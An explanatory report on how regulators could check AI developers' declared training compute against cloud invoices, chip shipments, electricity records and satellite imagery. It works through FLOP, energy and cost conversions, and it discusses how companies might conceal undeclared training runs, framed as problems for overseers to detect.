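# Checking AI developers' compute declarations against cloud, chip, power and satellite records

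## What developers declare and which outside records can test it

Some jurisdictions require companies that build large AI systems to tell a government how much computing went into their models. In these declarations, developers describe their chips, their sites and the work they did on them over a stated period. Researchers in AI governance have proposed checking declarations against records that the developer does not write, chiefly cloud bills, chip sales, electricity data and satellite or aerial images.

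If a developer declares three large training runs for the past year, an overseer, perhaps a national regulator or an international inspectorate, can examine the three models and conclude that each entry is roughly right. But that examination would not reveal a fourth run. To check whether the list is complete, the overseer must measure all the computing the developer had available and subtract what the three runs would have used. This comparison is called reconciliation. The residual is the computing that the outside records imply but the declaration does not account for.

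### Chips, runs and FLOP

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. During training, a program feeds the model text, images or other data and adjusts the parameters slightly after each batch. Developers usually start with one long pre-training run on a large amount of data, then refine the model in shorter runs. Inference is the use of the trained model, for instance to answer a customer's question. One answer takes very little computing, but a service with millions of users can require whole buildings of computers.

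Training and inference both run on AI chips, processors that do huge numbers of multiplications at once. Nvidia's H100 is often used as the standard for comparison. Operators install these chips by the thousand in data centers, buildings with large power connections and cooling equipment. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A chip-hour is one chip available or in use for one hour.

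The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include a worked example that converts chip-hours to FLOP. A model that needed 370,000 hours on H100 chips, assumed to run at half their peak speed, used 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. At the same rate, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 5.7 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips for a little over three weeks.

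On the same assumption, if the three declared runs total 10^26 FLOP, they account for about 57 million chip-hours. A cloud bill for 80 million would leave 23 million unexplained, enough for four more runs of 10^25 FLOP each. Ordinary inference, failed experiments or idle chips could also account for the gap, so the overseer would next ask the developer about it.

### What current rules make developers report

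The 10^25 FLOP threshold comes from the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more computing than that. The developer (the "provider" in the Act) must then assess and mitigate those risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack. *Article 52*, in the European Commission's online edition of the law as of 27 July 2026, requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. A lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, helps the Commission decide whether a model counts as general-purpose at all, which brings lighter documentation duties.

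Under the guidelines, which do not bind providers but on which the Commission bases its enforcement, a notification should contain the estimated FLOP to two significant figures and a description of how the provider arrived at them. Neither item is an inventory of chips or a list of data centers. The provider should make its estimate before the large pre-training run begins, so the first number the Commission sees may be a forecast. Providers may choose any method, provided that the result is, in their own "best judgement", accurate to within 30%. The European Commission describes two:

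- From the hardware: C = N × L × H × U, where N is the number of chips, L the duration in seconds, H the peak speed of a chip in FLOP per second, and U the share of that speed that the work achieves.
- From the model: C ≈ 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. This approximation holds for some large language models of the standard "dense" design, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token.

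Outsiders can do little to check the second formula, because P and D are often recorded only in the developer's files. The first is easier to check because chip makers publish H, and the companies that sold the chips, rented them out or supplied the power may have records that help establish N and L. Outsiders don't have access to the developer's figure for U and can at best make an informed guess.

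The 30% margin is generous for large runs. For a model that a provider reports at 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, it amounts to 10^25 FLOP, as much computing as a run that itself requires notification. The margin also matters near the threshold. A provider whose honest estimate is 9 × 10^24 FLOP has no duty to notify yet, although the true total could be 1.2 × 10^25. The guidelines tell such a provider to keep monitoring its usage.

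The European Commission exempts several kinds of computing from the total: model evaluations, exploratory research whose only product is what the staff learned, failed experiments in generating synthetic data, and the training of a "parent" model whose outputs are then used to train a smaller one. The total also excludes serving customers, because it covers only computing that contributes to the model's capabilities. All of this work uses chips and power, so a developer's cloud bills would show more computing than a truthful EU notification, possibly much more.

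*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the EU AI Act may cover models a company never releases to the public. But the Commission has to know that such a model exists. Article 52 allows it to designate a model that nobody notified if it "becomes aware" of one, and does not say how it would find out. The Commission has had enforcement powers over providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, and it sent its first formal requests for information later that month, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

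Rules elsewhere have been more limited or shorter-lived. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required reports from developers above a computing threshold and from companies hosting clusters (groups of linked chips) that exceeded 10^20 operations per second and had fast internal networks. A second order revoked it in January 2025. The United Kingdom relies on voluntary agreements under which its AI Security Institute tests models before release. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed all three approaches and found that each relies on figures the developers report themselves. None of the three jurisdictions had an independent technical way to check that a figure was accurate or that a developer had disclosed every relevant run.

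### Why computing is easier to check than code or data

In the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, independent scientists judge that current methods of interpreting models are too weak to verify a model's inner workings for another party. They think the amount of computing, its location and its split between training and inference can be verified now or in the near future. Tests of a company's public products miss whatever the developer runs only for itself, as Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper that had not yet been peer reviewed.

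Anyone with access to code and training data can copy them without a third party recording it, but large-scale computing needs thousands of scarce chips, a great deal of electricity and a site to house the equipment. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, one company, TSMC of Taiwan, manufactures roughly 90% of the most advanced AI chips, so an overseer who wants to count chips at the source has few manufacturers to check.

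Baker and colleagues propose to account for the use of high-end AI chips and to treat power as one of several clues to chip use, because electricity has many other uses and these chips have relatively few.

The physical trace also shrinks over time, because faster chips and more efficient training methods reduce the hardware needed for any given level of capability, making it easier to hide. Baker and colleagues doubt that anyone could police a fixed amount of computing indefinitely, and see verification as a way to monitor the frontier. They analyze only "large-scale" activity, which they define as thousands of high-end chips working for several months. The Commission calculates that about 2,600 H100s would reach the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP in three months, which is near the bottom of that range.

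### Four families of records

An earlier paper, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), lists ten ways to detect breaches of a treaty that limits training runs and data centers. A state could use five of them without the suspected state's consent: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data analysis and financial intelligence. Three more require access for inspections of data centers, chip factories and AI developers. The last two, location tracking for chips and automatic reports from the chips themselves, depend on agreements about hardware. The paper presents the list as a first step rather than a systematic survey, and it describes ways to evade the five methods that don't need consent, such as building underground or placing a data center inside a power plant.

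Cloud bills are not among the ten, probably because a government that wanted to break a treaty could pressure its own cloud companies. But when a regulator oversees a private developer, the cloud provider is often an independent third party, and its records are among the most useful available. The table below mainly covers this domestic case.

| Family of records | Who writes them | What they measure | What they cannot show |
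|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud contracts, bills and usage logs | Companies that rent out chips | Chip-hours per customer, type of chip, network layout | Work on chips the developer owns or rents from another provider |
| Chip sales, shipments and inventory counts | Chip and server makers, distributors, customs offices | Number and type of chips, and where they went | Whether anyone switched the chips on, and for what; stocks of older chips |
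| Electricity meters and grid filings | Utilities, grid operators, planning authorities | Power a site draws, or the most it may draw | Which computation used the power; electricity the site generates for itself |
| Satellite and aerial images | Satellite operators, survey firms | Size of buildings, cooling equipment, heat, dates of construction | The chips inside and their workload; underground sites |

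None of these records contains a count of FLOP. Chip-hours come closest, but the overseer still has to assume a value for U to estimate the size of a run from the bill. Estimating it from a photograph of a roof requires many more assumptions.

The second column matters because reconciliation fails if the developer supplies both sets of records. A company that runs its own data centers also keeps its own usage logs, so its overseer has to rely more on chip sellers and utilities. Ansari rates cloud billing data as usable now, since providers already collect them for commercial reasons, but notes that each provider sees only its own customers. Ansari found no published study of how often power data would raise a false alarm about training, so it is hard to say how far a regulator could rely on power data alone.

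### Undeclared use and undeclared sites

A developer can hide work by running it on chips the overseer knows about and leaving it out of the declaration, or it can keep chips at a site the overseer doesn't know about. The framework proposed by Baker and colleagues addresses both cases. Organizations would declare the large clusters they own and how they use large clusters. The overseer would then have to establish that the declared uses comply with the rules, that the known clusters did no undeclared large-scale work, and that no large undeclared clusters exist.

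Usage logs and a site's electricity consumption can help detect undeclared use, because they give a total that the declared work should explain. They don't help find a site that nobody suspects exists. To find one, the overseer has to start with chips that left the factory but appear in no declaration, or with a large new building that has no obvious purpose. Baker and colleagues note that a hidden cluster could also be inside a data center the overseer already knows about.

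A developer who wants to avoid detection will pick the route the overseer watches least well, so even very good cloud logs are little use if nobody is looking for hidden sites. A developer could also split the work between routes. Under a limit of 10^25 FLOP, it might run 6 × 10^24 on declared chips without reporting it and another 6 × 10^24 at a secret site, staying below the limit in each place but exceeding it overall. Baker and colleagues suggest a buffer, such as searching each place for violations half as large as the limit. The records would then have to be twice as precise.

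Baker and colleagues expect records of this kind to play only a supporting role in verification. Their framework has six main layers, each of which could in principle be sufficient on its own: security features built into AI chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors beside the chips, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. It lists satellite images, open sources such as news reports and social media, financial audits and information from data center suppliers separately as supplements, because these methods cover too little or are too easy to evade, even when implemented well. Accountants can receive forged documents, data centers can be built underwater or underground, and developers are getting better at spreading a single training run over many smaller sites. The main layers do include power measurement, but it relies on physically protected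 sensors inside the data center rather than monthly utility bills.

That ranking is based on a demanding case, in which a state is determined to conceal a violation and has the help of its chip designers, cloud companies and utilities. A company under domestic law would find concealment harder because it would have to persuade several independent firms to falsify their books. Evading the supplements can also expose a violator to the stronger layers. For example, a firm that builds underwater to escape satellites must hire one of the few contractors able to do it, and the contractor's employees may talk.

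Cloud providers, customs offices and utilities already keep their records. By contrast, Baker and colleagues expect the verification layers that rely on chips, taps and sensors to remain open to circumvention until substantial further research is done. Ansari cites an estimate that meters built into the chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips carry them.

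## Converting a declaration into expected chips, energy and cost

A developer declares its training runs in FLOP, but cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, utilities meter megawatt-hours and accountants count dollars. Before an overseer can compare them, it has to work out what the declared runs should have needed in each unit. Four formulas are enough for a first estimate:

- FLOP = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilization
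- IT power = chips × server power per chip × IT overhead
- Facility energy = IT energy × PUE
- Cost = chip-hours × price

The first formula is the European Commission's hardware method, with U written out as utilization. IT power is the power that servers and network equipment draw, and IT energy is that power added up over time. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data center's total electricity use divided by the electricity that reaches its IT equipment.

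Suppose a developer declares that it had 100,000 H100 chips for a full year, each averaging 3.5 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second.

### From chip-hours to FLOP

A year has 8,760 hours, so the developer had 876 million chip-hours. At the declared speed, its chips performed 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP, equal to 110 runs at the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. One run of that size takes about 8 million chip-hours, or 0.9% of the year's total. Using every chip, the developer could finish it in a little over three days.

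The Commission's example came to only 5.7 million because it assumed half of peak speed, while the developer here gets about 35%. An H100's peak speed with 16-bit numbers is 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, the figure used in *Mecellem Models* (2026), a report on Turkish language models for legal text.

The developer measures utilization by multiplying the number of tokens the chips process per second by the FLOP the model needs per token, then dividing by the chips' combined peak speed.

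The number of FLOP per token depends mostly on the number of parameters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, explains the usual factor of 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition in the forward pass through the model. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. A second term covers attention, the step that relates each token to the others, and grows with the length of the text.

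That second term can be large. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) gives the full calculation for a model with 8 billion parameters and texts of 8,192 tokens. The result is 5.8 × 10^10 FLOP per token, 20% more than the short formula gives (6 times the number of parameters). With texts four times as long, the full formula would give double the short formula's result.

An overseer also has to know which parameters to count. Many recent models have a "mixture-of-experts" design, in which each token passes through only a small part of the model. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 501.3 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active for any one token, pre-trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. Based on the active parameters, pre-training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. Using the total by mistake would give 7.2 ×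 10^25 FLOP, seven times the threshold.

### How uncertain utilization is

Published utilization figures range from under 10% to over 50%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* advises engineers to aim for more than 40% and lists 46% for PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters that ran on 6,144 chips. *Neurograf v1* (2026), which describes a family of Romanian models, reports 48–52% on four H100s for its mid-sized models and much lower figures for the smallest and largest. The Turkish models reached about 19–21% on H100s in a supercomputer.

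The Beam report gives utilization of 21% in steady operation and 18% once restarts are counted. Utilization fell to 13.7% and 7.7% in midtraining, a phase after pre-training in which the model learned to handle very long texts. A single average for the whole project would hide most of this variation, so an overseer should ask for the utilization in each phase.

Much of the loss comes from chips waiting for data from one another. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* estimates that one common method of exchanging data adds an overhead of roughly 10–15% on 64 chips. According to the same guide, scattering a job at random over a 512-chip cluster can make it take two to three times as long. The job would then use two to three times as many chip-hours for the same FLOP, and the cloud bill would not show the reason.

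A dishonest developer could hide work by understating its chips' utilization while reporting its total chip-hours accurately. If its chips ran at 35% of peak but it declared 30%, the declared runs would appear to use all 876 million chip-hours, although they needed only six-sevenths of them. The remaining 125 million chip-hours are enough for about 16 undeclared runs of 10^25 FLOP. Published utilization figures vary enough that an outsider would have no reason to find 30% suspicious.

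The overseer can narrow the range by asking for the raw measurement of tokens per second per chip and having the developer repeat a short stretch of training on the same cluster. It should not accept the "GPU utilization" figure that monitoring software often displays. (The H100 is a type of GPU.) *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) points out that this figure can stay high while a chip waits for its memory and does little arithmetic.

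### How the number format changes the total

Chips calculate faster with less precise numbers. An H100's peak with 8-bit numbers is 1.979 × 10^15 FLOP per second, twice its 16-bit peak. Epoch AI, a research institute that maintains a database of large AI data centers, believes most frontier training runs now use 8-bit numbers. The example developer's 3.5 × 10^14 FLOP per second is 35% of the 16-bit peak but 18% of the 8-bit peak.

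The table below holds the developer's 876 million chip-hours fixed and varies the other inputs.

| Number format | Utilization | FLOP in the year | Chip-hours for a run of 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 20% | 0.6 × 10^27 | 14.0 million |
| 16-bit | 35% | 1.1 × 10^27 | 8.0 million |
| 16-bit | 50% | 1.6 × 10^27 | 5.6 million |
| 8-bit | 20% | 1.2 × 10^27 | 7.0 million |
| 8-bit | 35% | 2.2 × 10^27 | 4.0 million |
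| 8-bit | 50% | 3.1 × 10^27 | 2.8 million |

The highest total is five times the lowest. Most large runs probably can't achieve the last row, because chips that finish their arithmetic sooner tend to spend a larger share of their time waiting. But even the three middle values, from 1.1 to 1.6 × 10^27, differ by more than the 30% margin the Commission allows.

Utilization and peak speed have to refer to the same number format, but published papers often calculate utilization against a different format from the one the run used. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI infrastructure, uses the 16-bit peak of each chip it tests. *Format-Aware Fusion* does the same for 4-bit training, so its percentage measures useful work rather than how busy the 4-bit circuits were. An overseer who multiplied a 35% utilization from such a paper by the 8-bit peak would count twice as many FLOP as the chips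 performed.

Using the speeds in Nvidia's data sheets can double the estimate a second time. The sheets normally list the speed for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the zeros. Epoch AI halves that number because most work can't use sparse calculations. Making both mistakes on the same run would inflate the estimate fourfold.

Chip-hours avoid all of these problems, so it makes sense to convert declared FLOP to chip-hours once, using the developer's own throughput data, and to compare chip-hours from then on.

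### From chips to power and energy

An H100 has a thermal design power of 700 watts, which is roughly the most it draws for any length of time. The server around it also contains ordinary processors, memory and fans. In its separate database of GPU clusters, Epoch AI multiplies the chip's power by 1.82 to account for the rest of the equipment, which gives 1.275 kW per chip. It takes this factor from the specifications of Nvidia's DGX H100 server.

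In its data center database, Epoch AI adds 14% for IT equipment outside the AI servers, which brings the example developer's IT power to 100,000 × 1.275 kW × 1.14, or 145 MW. The cluster database leaves out this 14% because its method counts network switches and storage as part of the 1.82 multiplier, so it would give about 127 MW. Both methods are reasonable, but their estimates differ by about 18 MW, more than a dozen times the 1.3 MW that a run of 10^25 FLOP uses when averaged over a year. Checkers can use the server maker's specifications and the developer's equipment list to determine which method fits.

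Epoch AI converts IT power to the whole site's maximum draw by assuming a PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others, unless it has better evidence. The site in the example would need 174 MW at a PUE of 1.2, or 203 MW at 1.4. Both values are peak PUEs, meaning the ratio of the most the site can draw to the most its IT equipment can draw. To calculate energy over a year, the overseer needs the average PUE, which tends to be a little lower because cooling systems work hardest on hot days.

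Average PUE varies between companies. Google's was 1.09 across its data centers in 2025, while the Uptime Institute reports an average of 1.44 for data centers of 30 MW or more. Specialized AI data centers in the United States averaged 1.14 in 2023, according to a government report that Epoch AI cites.

With every server at its rated maximum all year and a PUE of 1.2, the developer would use about 1,530 GWh, and a run of 10^25 FLOP would use about 14 GWh. A PUE of 1.09 would lower the year's total to 1,390 GWh, and one of 1.44 would raise it to 1,830 GWh. The difference of about 440 GWh would power more than 30 such runs. The developer could remove most of this uncertainty by declaring each site's PUE and showing the meter readings behind it.

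These totals are upper limits, because servers draw less power when their chips are idle or waiting. A meter reading of 1,300 GWh would fit an honest declaration, but it would also fit one that exaggerates how long the chips sat idle.

### From chip-hours to cost

The price of renting an H100 depends on who rents it and for how long. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that an index of completed rentals stood at $2.74 per chip-hour on 16 October 2026. At that price, the developer's year of compute would cost $2.4 billion, and a run of 10^25 FLOP about $22 million. *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, by the research firm SemiAnalysis, gives a similar price of $2.82, from an index that combines market prices with surveys.

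Other prices vary much more. The median advertised price that week was $3.53. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* lists $5.19 for reserved H100s in most US regions, in a price list due for an update in October 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) found that the price of one-year contracts fell to $1.70 in October 2025 and rose to $2.35 by March 2026. The same 876 million chip-hours would cost $1.5 billion at the lowest price and $4.5 billion at the highest.

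A public index of rental prices can't replace the contract. SemiAnalysis says that most rentals by volume run six months or longer at privately negotiated prices, and that AI developers dominate the four- and five-year deals. It also knows of H100 contracts that customers renewed at the price they had agreed two or three years earlier. Dina (2026) reported in *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October* that the exchange operator CME would list futures on H100 and B200 rental prices. These futures would give overseers a public reference price, but not the price in a contract from 2024.

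For a developer that owns its chips, the rental price is only a rough guide to the value of the computing, because its costs are hardware, buildings and electricity. Even when a developer rents chips, its total spending in dollars is weak evidence of how much computing it used unless the overseer also has the price per chip-hour.

The example developer's annual $2.4 billion is small by current standards. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. At that rate, it would spend $2.4 billion in about three weeks.

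### Newer chips and a site of one million H100e

The H100 is no longer the newest chip. Reflection refined Beam on 10,500 of Nvidia's GB300s, and AWS rents out B200s and B300s. To add up different chips, analysts still use the H100 as the unit, converting each chip to H100-equivalents (H100e) by dividing its peak 8-bit speed by the H100's. Epoch AI counts one TPUv7, a chip designed by Google, as about 2.3 H100e. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped roughly 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, with a combined capacity of 2 million H100e.

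The table scales the example up tenfold, for a site that holds one million actual H100s.

| Quantity | One run of 10^25 FLOP | 100,000 H100s for a year | 1,000,000 H100s for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 7.9 million | 876 million | 8.76 billion |
| FLOP | 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^27 | 1.1 × 10^28 |
| IT power | depends on the number of chips | 145 MW | 1,450 MW |
| Facility energy at full power, PUE 1.2 | 14 GWh | 1,530 GWh | 15,300 GWh |
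| Rental cost at $2.74 | $22 million | $2.4 billion | $24 billion |

At a site this large, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes less than 0.1% of the year's computing, or about eight hours on all the chips. A 1% error in the overseer's estimate would be large enough to cover 11 such runs.

A real site with a capacity of one million H100e would probably use newer chips and need less power. SemiAnalysis equates a 50 MW cluster with about 24,000 GB300s. If each GB300 is worth about 2.5 H100e, the site would need 400,000 of them and roughly 830 MW, compared with 1,450 MW if it used H100s. An overseer who knew only the H100e total could misestimate the site's power needs by hundreds of megawatts.

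Prices aren't proportional to H100e either. AWS charges $14.04 an hour for a B300, 2.7 times its US price for an H100. It charges 2.4 times as much for a B200 as for an H100, but in the SemiAnalysis indexes a B200 costs only about 1.3 times as much. The overseer should calculate power and cost from the actual chips, and use H100e only to add up computing capacity.

### What a usable declaration must contain

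The FLOP total in an EU notification is too little for the other three formulas. To apply them all, an overseer would need at least the following:

- The period, with the number of chips in operation each month. Chips can take weeks or months to go from delivery to use. A developer that started the year with none and added them at a steady pace until it had 100,000 had only 438 million chip-hours.
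- Every site, with its address, chips, average PUE and any on-site power plant. Meters and satellite images cover particular places, so an overseer can't check them against a company-wide total.
- The exact chip types. A GB200 "superchip" contains two B200 chips, but Epoch AI finds that people in the industry who mention 50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips usually mean 50,000 B200s. Reading such a number literally would double the count.
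- For each training run, the chip-hours, tokens, total and active parameters, text length, number format, and tokens per second per chip. If the developer also states its utilization, it should name the peak speed it used.
- Chip-hours spent on inference, experiments, failed runs and restarts, and chip-hours during which the chips sat idle.
- Rented capacity, with the supplier and contract, and any capacity the developer rents out to others.

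The list of runs has to include refinement as well as pre-training. Reflection used 10,500 GB300s for four weeks of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training program rewards success. This took about 7 million chip-hours, or nearly 18 million in H100e, more than twice what the example developer needs for a run of 10^25 FLOP. It probably used fewer FLOP than the same number of chip-hours of pre-training would, since much of the work is generating text, which uses the chips less efficiently. But a declaration covering only pre-training would leave all of those chip-hours unexplained.

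Idle time, failed runs and experiments can also make up a large share of the total. If declared runs and serving customers use 80% of the example developer's chip-hours, the remaining 175 million would be enough for 22 runs of 10^25 FLOP each. A declaration that will be checked against other records should therefore include all three categories, even where the EU rules exempt them. They are also the easiest to inflate, because idle chips produce no output and a failed run may leave no finished model to examine. If the developer gave start and end times for each failed run and each long idle period, the overseer could check at least some of them against usage logs or electricity data.

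Declarations need to cover rented capacity because some of the leading developers own few chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent the vast majority of the computing they use, and Epoch AI's ownership figures list those chips under the cloud companies. The same chips can also be rented out more than once. SemiAnalysis describes deals in which a large cloud company rents a cluster from a smaller one and resells the capacity to an AI developer, and it has heard of customers subletting parts of their clusters. The overseer would count the same chips several times if every company involved declared them as its own, and would miss them if each company left them for the next one to declare. If declarations named the supplier, the customer and the dates for each block of rented chips, the overseer could match the entries and count each chip once.

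## Cloud contracts, bills and usage logs

A cloud provider has to record how many chips it rents to each customer, and for how long, to bill them. It also has a contract stating the customer's name, the reserved capacity, the price and the dates, and it collects technical data to keep its machines running. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) used interviews, privacy policies and other public information to work out which records providers keep and how easily a customer could distort them.

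| Record | Typical contents | Do providers keep it? | Can the customer distort it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identity | Name, billing address, payment details, internet addresses, times of access | Yes | Yes, much of it |
| Billing data | Type and number of machines, hours of use | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Cluster data | Power draw, network traffic between servers | Yes | By changing how the job runs, probably at a cost in speed |
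| Server data | How busy each chip and its memory are | Some do | By changing how the job runs, probably at a cost in speed |
| Job contents | Code, training data, settings | No, by design | Not applicable |

Billing data is the best starting point because it is the hardest to distort. Providers charge for on-demand servers in increments of a second to an hour, so those bills give a good idea of when the customer was using them. But reservations last from days to months or longer, and their invoices may not show when jobs ran. The provider would then have to infer those times from the servers' power use and the traffic between them.

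The network layout helps show how large a single job could have been. A customer with 20,000 chips on one fast network can use them all for the same training run, which is much harder with four unconnected clusters of 5,000. Providers also meter the data entering and leaving a cluster, which can show whether machines elsewhere took part.

No major provider publishes exactly how it allocates, measures and invoices usage. Before comparing providers' figures, an overseer would need each provider to explain its system.

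### From invoices to a residual

The overseer first needs a complete list of the developer's cloud providers. State of AI Report's *Compute Index* (2026) lists OpenAI contracts with Oracle ($300 billion), Microsoft ($250 billion), AWS ($38 billion) and CoreWeave ($22.4 billion), among others. Even the smallest of these four, CoreWeave's, would pay for about 8 billion chip-hours at $2.74 per H100-hour, enough for 1,000 runs of 10^25 FLOP. The overseer should therefore also ask providers that the developer didn't name whether the developer is a customer.

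The next step is to convert each invoice to chip-hours. Some bills count server-hours, and a standard H100 server contains eight chips, so reading server-hours as chip-hours would understate the total by a factor of eight.

Suppose that the developer with 100,000 H100s rents all of them and declares 876 million chip-hours for the year. The overseer obtains four invoices from three providers:

| Invoice | Chips and period | Chip-hours (millions) | Chip-hours to count (millions) |
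|---|---|---|---|
| Provider A to the developer | 60,000 for 12 months | 526 | 526 |
| Provider B to the developer | 40,000 for 12 months | 350 | 350 |
| Provider C to provider B | 15,000 for 12 months | 131 | 0 |
| Provider C to the developer's affiliate | 10,000 for 6 months | 44 | 44 |
| Total | | 1,051 | 920 |

The chips that provider B rents out include 15,000 from provider C, so those 15,000 appear on two invoices. The overseer should count only the invoice to the company that ran the jobs. Cluster names and dates are the easiest way to spot the duplicate. Microsoft resells capacity in this way, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

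After this correction, the bills total 44 million chip-hours more than the developer declared, enough for five runs of 10^25 FLOP. All of the excess comes from the affiliate's rental, so the bills would have matched the declaration exactly if the overseer had not known about the affiliate.

Estimating compute from the dollar amount of a bill would be less reliable. In June 2026, Oracle reported that in many of its large AI contracts the customer had prepaid for the chips or bought them and supplied them to Oracle. This hardware accounted for $75 billion of the contracts' value. A customer that supplies its own chips presumably pays Oracle much less per hour, so dividing its bill by the market price of a chip-hour would greatly underestimate the chip-hours it used.

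### What the customer paid for and what it ran

A customer pays for reserved chips whether it uses them or not. Heim and colleagues apply the hardware formula to such a bill, with an assumed utilization, and call the result a "theoretical" compute budget. The estimate is most useful as an upper limit. For example, 2,000 H100s reserved for a month provide about 1.5 million chip-hours. A run of 10^25 FLOP would need 2.8 million even at half the chips' 8-bit peak, so the overseer can rule it out without knowing what the customer ran.

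Bills are much less help when a developer claims that its chips were idle. If the example developer said that it had left 100 million chip-hours unused, its invoices would be the same as if it had spent them on 12 undeclared runs. To tell the difference, the overseer needs what Heim and colleagues call "empirical" measurements:

- Counters inside each chip, which record how many instructions it executed. Reading them may require the chip maker's software and privileged access to the server.
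- The rate at which data moves in and out of the chip's memory.
- Traffic between chips and between servers, which indicates which of them were working together.
- Power draw, which is much higher when a server is working than when it is idle. It doesn't rise in proportion to the arithmetic, so the provider would have to calibrate it for each type of chip.

Providers can measure power and the traffic between servers without access to the customer's software. These measurements would show if a cluster that a developer had reported as idle drew nearly full power for weeks. They are less useful for telling one job from another. Even a perfect count of operations gives only an upper limit on the compute used by any single run, because some operations may have belonged to other work.

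Providers keep such data for as long as the law or their business requires, which may not be long enough for an annual check. An overseer who wants to use the data should tell providers in advance what to keep.

Providers also use "utilization" in a different sense. Clay Magouyrk, one of Oracle's two chief executives, told investors in September 2026 that the company's GPU utilization was 97.9%, according to Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures*. He then discussed renewals and resale, so he almost certainly meant the share of Oracle's chips that customers were renting. An overseer who put 97.9% into the FLOP formula instead of 35% would nearly triple the estimate.

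### Missing and divided bills

A developer that owns its chips doesn't receive a cloud bill for using them. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI teams presumably run mostly on chips that their parent companies own. Heim and colleagues would give these parent companies the same duties as any other provider, so that a developer couldn't avoid the rules by calling its usage internal. Usage records would then exist, but the developer's parent company would write them. A total for all of Google's chips wouldn't show how much DeepMind used, because Google divides them between DeepMind, its own products and its cloud customers.

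Some providers are separate companies with a stake in the developer's success, such as Microsoft with OpenAI and Amazon with Anthropic. Heim and colleagues warn that both partners gain from fast AI progress, which gives them unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports. The researchers suggest extra outside scrutiny, whistleblower protection and possibly antitrust limits on the closest partnerships.

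The risk is probably greater for an investor's usage logs than for its bills, so the overseer can trust the bills more. A listed company that hid a large invoice would also have to misstate its revenue to auditors and shareholders, but it could alter a log of when a cluster was busy without changing its accounts.

A developer can also split its record between accounts or providers. For example, it could rent 10,000 H100s from one provider for 20 days, then move the half-trained model to another provider and continue on the same number of chips for 20 more days. Each provider would see only half of a run that exceeds the EU threshold. Banks use the term "structuring" for a similar trick, in which a customer breaks up a large payment to stay below the amount that triggers a report.

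Heim and colleagues propose that providers record the rate of computing as well as the total. In this example, each provider would see a customer with enough chips to reach the threshold in 33 days, which would give the provider a reason to ask what the customer did before and afterwards. The second provider might also notice that the customer uploaded a large file before starting.

Affiliates are harder to deal with because their accounts are under different names. Banks investigate who ultimately owns or controls a high-risk customer (its "beneficial owner"), and cloud providers could do the same for the few customers that rent thousands of chips. A determined customer can still set up a company with no formal tie to the developer. The provider might then notice only that a firm with no known products was renting a very large cluster.

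### Providers as record keepers and verifiers

*Governing Through the Cloud* proposes a wider role for cloud providers as intermediaries between AI developers and regulators, much like the role of banks in fighting money laundering. As record keepers, providers would retain data on their largest customers and give regulators high-level figures on request. As verifiers, they would compare that data with customers' declarations. For example, if a developer claimed to have used a cluster to train several small models instead of one large one, the provider would check whether the usage data fitted that claim and flag the case if it didn't.

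Regulators could spot-check less risky work, as tax authorities do with selective audits, and require continuous monitoring for the rest. Providers could also refuse to rent out a large cluster until the developer proved it had notified the government of its training run.

Providers would not read customers' code or training data, and they would keep detailed usage data confidential unless an investigation or court case required it. In one version of the scheme, they would report only when they had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. This protects customers, but a regulator who hears only about suspicious cases can't add up a developer's total compute to check its declaration, and no single provider has enough information to suspect a developer that splits its work well among providers. Monthly reports of each large customer's chip-hours, by type of chip, would solve most of this problem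 while revealing little about the customer's work.

Even that figure would interest a competitor, and Heim and colleagues acknowledge that some of the more detailed server data could reveal something about what a customer is processing. They hope that "confidential computing" will eventually let a customer prove a specific fact about a job, such as which data it used, without revealing anything else. Some chips, including the H100, already have the necessary hardware, but when Heim and colleagues wrote, nobody had fully tested the method in commercial use.

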